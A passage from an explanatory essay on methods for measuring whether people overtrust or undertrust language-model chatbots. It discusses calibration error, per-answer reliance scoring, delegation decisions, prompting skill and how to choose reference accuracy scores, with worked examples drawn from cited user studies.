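| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% | at least +25 | overtrust |

Each row compares the same user belief with the answer to a different question. "How accurate is this chatbot?" could mean any of the three, so a survey that asks it can't establish which row applies. A researcher could instead ask, "If you described these symptoms to the chatbot, how likely is it that it would mention a condition that doctors consider relevant?" The middle row is then the right reference, and it largely avoids the circularity problem. Rewording the question is easy and would probably improve such a study more than a better questionnaire would.

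### What people think models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, matched question and reference closely. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers grouped these estimates by size and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy:

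$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of estimates in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a person is 90% confident in half the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. Their error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points.

People's estimates of whether the models were right had much larger errors than the models' own internal probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. But the researchers had picked the questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right and Google's PaLM 2 got 50%. The researchers had trouble finding enough questions on which the models were very unsure, so the models would probably have done better on a random sample. Someone who gave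 every answer a 75% chance of being right would overtrust GPT-3.5 by 20 points on the chosen questions but be well calibrated on a set where it got 75% right. The experiment therefore shows that people overtrusted the answers they were shown, but not that they would overestimate the same models in everyday use.

A second result depends less on the choice of questions, because its measure isn't affected by how many answers are right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. People scored about 59% to 60%, and the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, where guessing would score 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

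People's confidence in the model's answers was better calibrated when the wording of an answer ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal probability. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, though, because most of them had no better source. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

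Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured reliance through people's behavior in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. In English, they relied on confident openings 66.3% of the time. Because participants never saw full answers, the researchers estimated the risk of relying on a wrong one by multiplying this rate by how often each model was wrong when it sounded confident on MMLU. The same reliance rate gives a risk of 7.5% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

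The same data also give the opposite error, in which someone looks up an answer that the model would have got right:

| Model | Relied on a wrong answer | Looked up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 20.9% |

By this count, people relied too little on GPT-4o about four times as often as they relied on it too much, while with Llama-3.1-8B relying too much was the more common error. Relying too little is the less serious error, since looking something up takes only a little time. The error rates in both rows come from a different test. If GPT-4o knew nearly all the capitals, the participants' caution would have been almost entirely unnecessary. The comparison between languages is firmer because it doesn't depend on any error rate. The same people relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether it sounded sure or unsure, though judging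 whether they relied on it too much in Japanese would require an error rate.

### Scoring reliance answer by answer

Researchers can avoid choosing a general score by checking whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that do this. In most of them, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. About half of the studies score only whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Nearly as many also use the person's first answer, and count only cases in which it conflicted with the advice and one of the two was right.

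| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Ignoring the first answer | Using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct reliance on AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect reliance on AI |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
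| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The fifth row shows why the first answer is useful. A person who makes the same mistake as the AI may have ignored the advice completely, and calling that overreliance attributes to the AI's influence an error the person had already made. The labels also differ, and two of the 22 studies use a third scheme that calls the case in the top row "beneficial over-reliance".

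*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* applies this kind of scoring to physicians. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. With a supporting citation, physicians adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The model's score on a dermatology exam would be irrelevant to these results, because reliance is judged by whether each answer was right.

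But a study brings a general score back in when it combines the two rates into one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. If the advice is right a share *p* of the time, the share of appropriate decisions is

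$$A=p\cdot\text{(right advice followed)}+(1-p)\cdot\text{(wrong advice overridden)}.$$

With *p* at 75%, the second interface scores 67% and the first 62%. If the AI had been right only 30% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the first would have scored higher, by 51% to 48%. The second interface mainly made people more willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 12 points with the first interface and 13 with the second, so they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. Studies should therefore report how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, not only the total.

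Scoring single answers can also be unfair to the user, because it counts accepting a false answer as overreliance. Someone who accepts an answer from a source that is right 95% of the time, with no sign that anything is wrong, has decided sensibly even if the answer turns out to be false.

### Deciding whether to use the tool at all

There are no answers to score when a person never opens a chatbot, or when they hand over a whole job and never look at the steps. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which a person can reject each suggestion, from delegation, in which they must accept or reject the system as a whole. Having an agent rewrite a program overnight is closer to delegation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance to include both accepting wrong output and delegating decisions that a person shouldn't delegate.

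A person can judge a model's individual answers well but misjudge when to consult it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that software engineers generally checked what language models produced but increasingly asked a model before they tried documentation, colleagues or their own experience. They would look well calibrated if scored answer by answer, but whether they were right to ask the model first depends on how good its answers to such questions are on average, compared with those other sources. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and cites work in which people hesitated to accept predictions from models that were much more accurate than humans.

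An experiment could test these decisions directly by asking lawyers which questions they would give to a model, then randomly assigning half of the questions to be answered with the model and half without it, regardless of the lawyers' choices. Suppose the lawyers wanted to answer both the tax and the deposit questions themselves. If they get 80% of the tax questions right with the model and 65% without it, they were wrong to avoid it for those questions. If they get 50% of the deposit questions right with it and 65% without it, they were right to avoid it. This assumes that only accuracy matters, though a lawyer might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to save hours of work. The experiment needs no general capability profile, but it does need averages for one product, one group of users and a few kinds of question. Those averages are a small profile that would go out of date when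 the product changed.

### Undertrust or poor prompting

People who get little from a model may expect too little of it, or they may not know how to ask. Consider three lawyers who use the same product, in which the best known prompt gets 75% of questions right:

| Lawyer | Accuracy with own prompts | Expected accuracy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | calibrated, but prompts poorly |
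| B | 75% | 45% | undertrusts by 30 points |
| C | 45% | 30% | undertrusts by 15 points and prompts poorly |

A study that compared expectations with the best score would classify both A and B as undertrusting the model by 30 points. But B needs evidence that the answers are good, while A needs a lesson in prompting. Reassurance could lead A to start accepting answers that are wrong more than half the time. Ding and colleagues' chatbot gives this kind of reassurance when it detects undertrust, telling the user that the system "performs well in general".

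To tell these cases apart, researchers have to keep each participant's prompts and the model's replies. They can grade the replies to measure how accurate the model was for that person, then rerun the same tasks with a fuller prompt. The gap between the accuracy the person expected and the accuracy they got shows how far they overtrusted or undertrusted the model. Any improvement in the rerun shows how much accuracy they missed because of their prompting. ChatBench recorded the model's replies to each user, which makes the grading possible.

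Lawyers and patients may be unwilling or unable to share their conversation logs, and a log doesn't show what a person left out. Bean and colleagues could identify missing symptoms only because they had written the scenarios. Low trust can also cause bad prompts, since someone who expects a useless answer may not bother to describe the problem properly. To check for this, researchers could give some participants a ready-made prompt and others accurate figures on how the model does with well-written questions. If the figures alone led people to write fuller prompts, low trust was probably part of the problem. If only the ready-made prompt helped, participants more likely didn't know what to include.

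### Naming the setup and the task

Every study could at least name the configuration behind its reference score. Steyvers and colleagues call one of their models GPT-4o but list the version in their methods section as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. A reader who used GPT-4o's accuracy to check whether participants had overtrusted the model would have the wrong reference score. Naming the configuration makes such errors easy to catch, but researchers still have to decide which configuration to use.

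Choosing is easier once the study has a definite task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates how well anyone knows an AI system's trustworthiness for a "target task", such as answering questions about nuclear science. For performance, a system is at level 1 if nobody knows how well it does and at level 2 if someone has measured it on a similar task. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the target task itself, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well the end users do at their own work. The ratings describe how much people know about a system, so a poor system that researchers have tested thoroughly can rate highly. For the lawyer with questions about leases, a published score on a general legal benchmark would reach level 2 at best. Steinmetz and colleagues admit that level 4 is an aspiration for most systems,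 but it has the advantage of reporting the system's performance and its users' performance separately.

When more than one reference is still defensible, researchers can report a band. If *B* is the set of references and *H* is what the person expects, then

$$\text{overtrust if } H>\max B,\qquad \text{undertrust if } H<\min B,$$

and anything in between depends on which reference one prefers. For a lawyer who uses both the chat window (60%) and the harness that searches the file (90%), an expectation of 95% is overtrust and one of 50% is undertrust. An expectation of 75% is neither until the lawyer says which product they have in mind. This is more honest than a single number, and it still identifies the clearest cases.

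Adding references can widen the band until almost any expectation counts as acceptable. With all three figures from the medical trial, the band runs from under 34.5% to 94.9%, and the user who expects 60% falls inside it. If the researcher leaves out participants' final answers because of the circularity problem, the band starts at about 69%, and the same user undertrusts the chatbot by at least 9 points. Researchers should therefore settle on the band, and their reasons for it, before collecting data.
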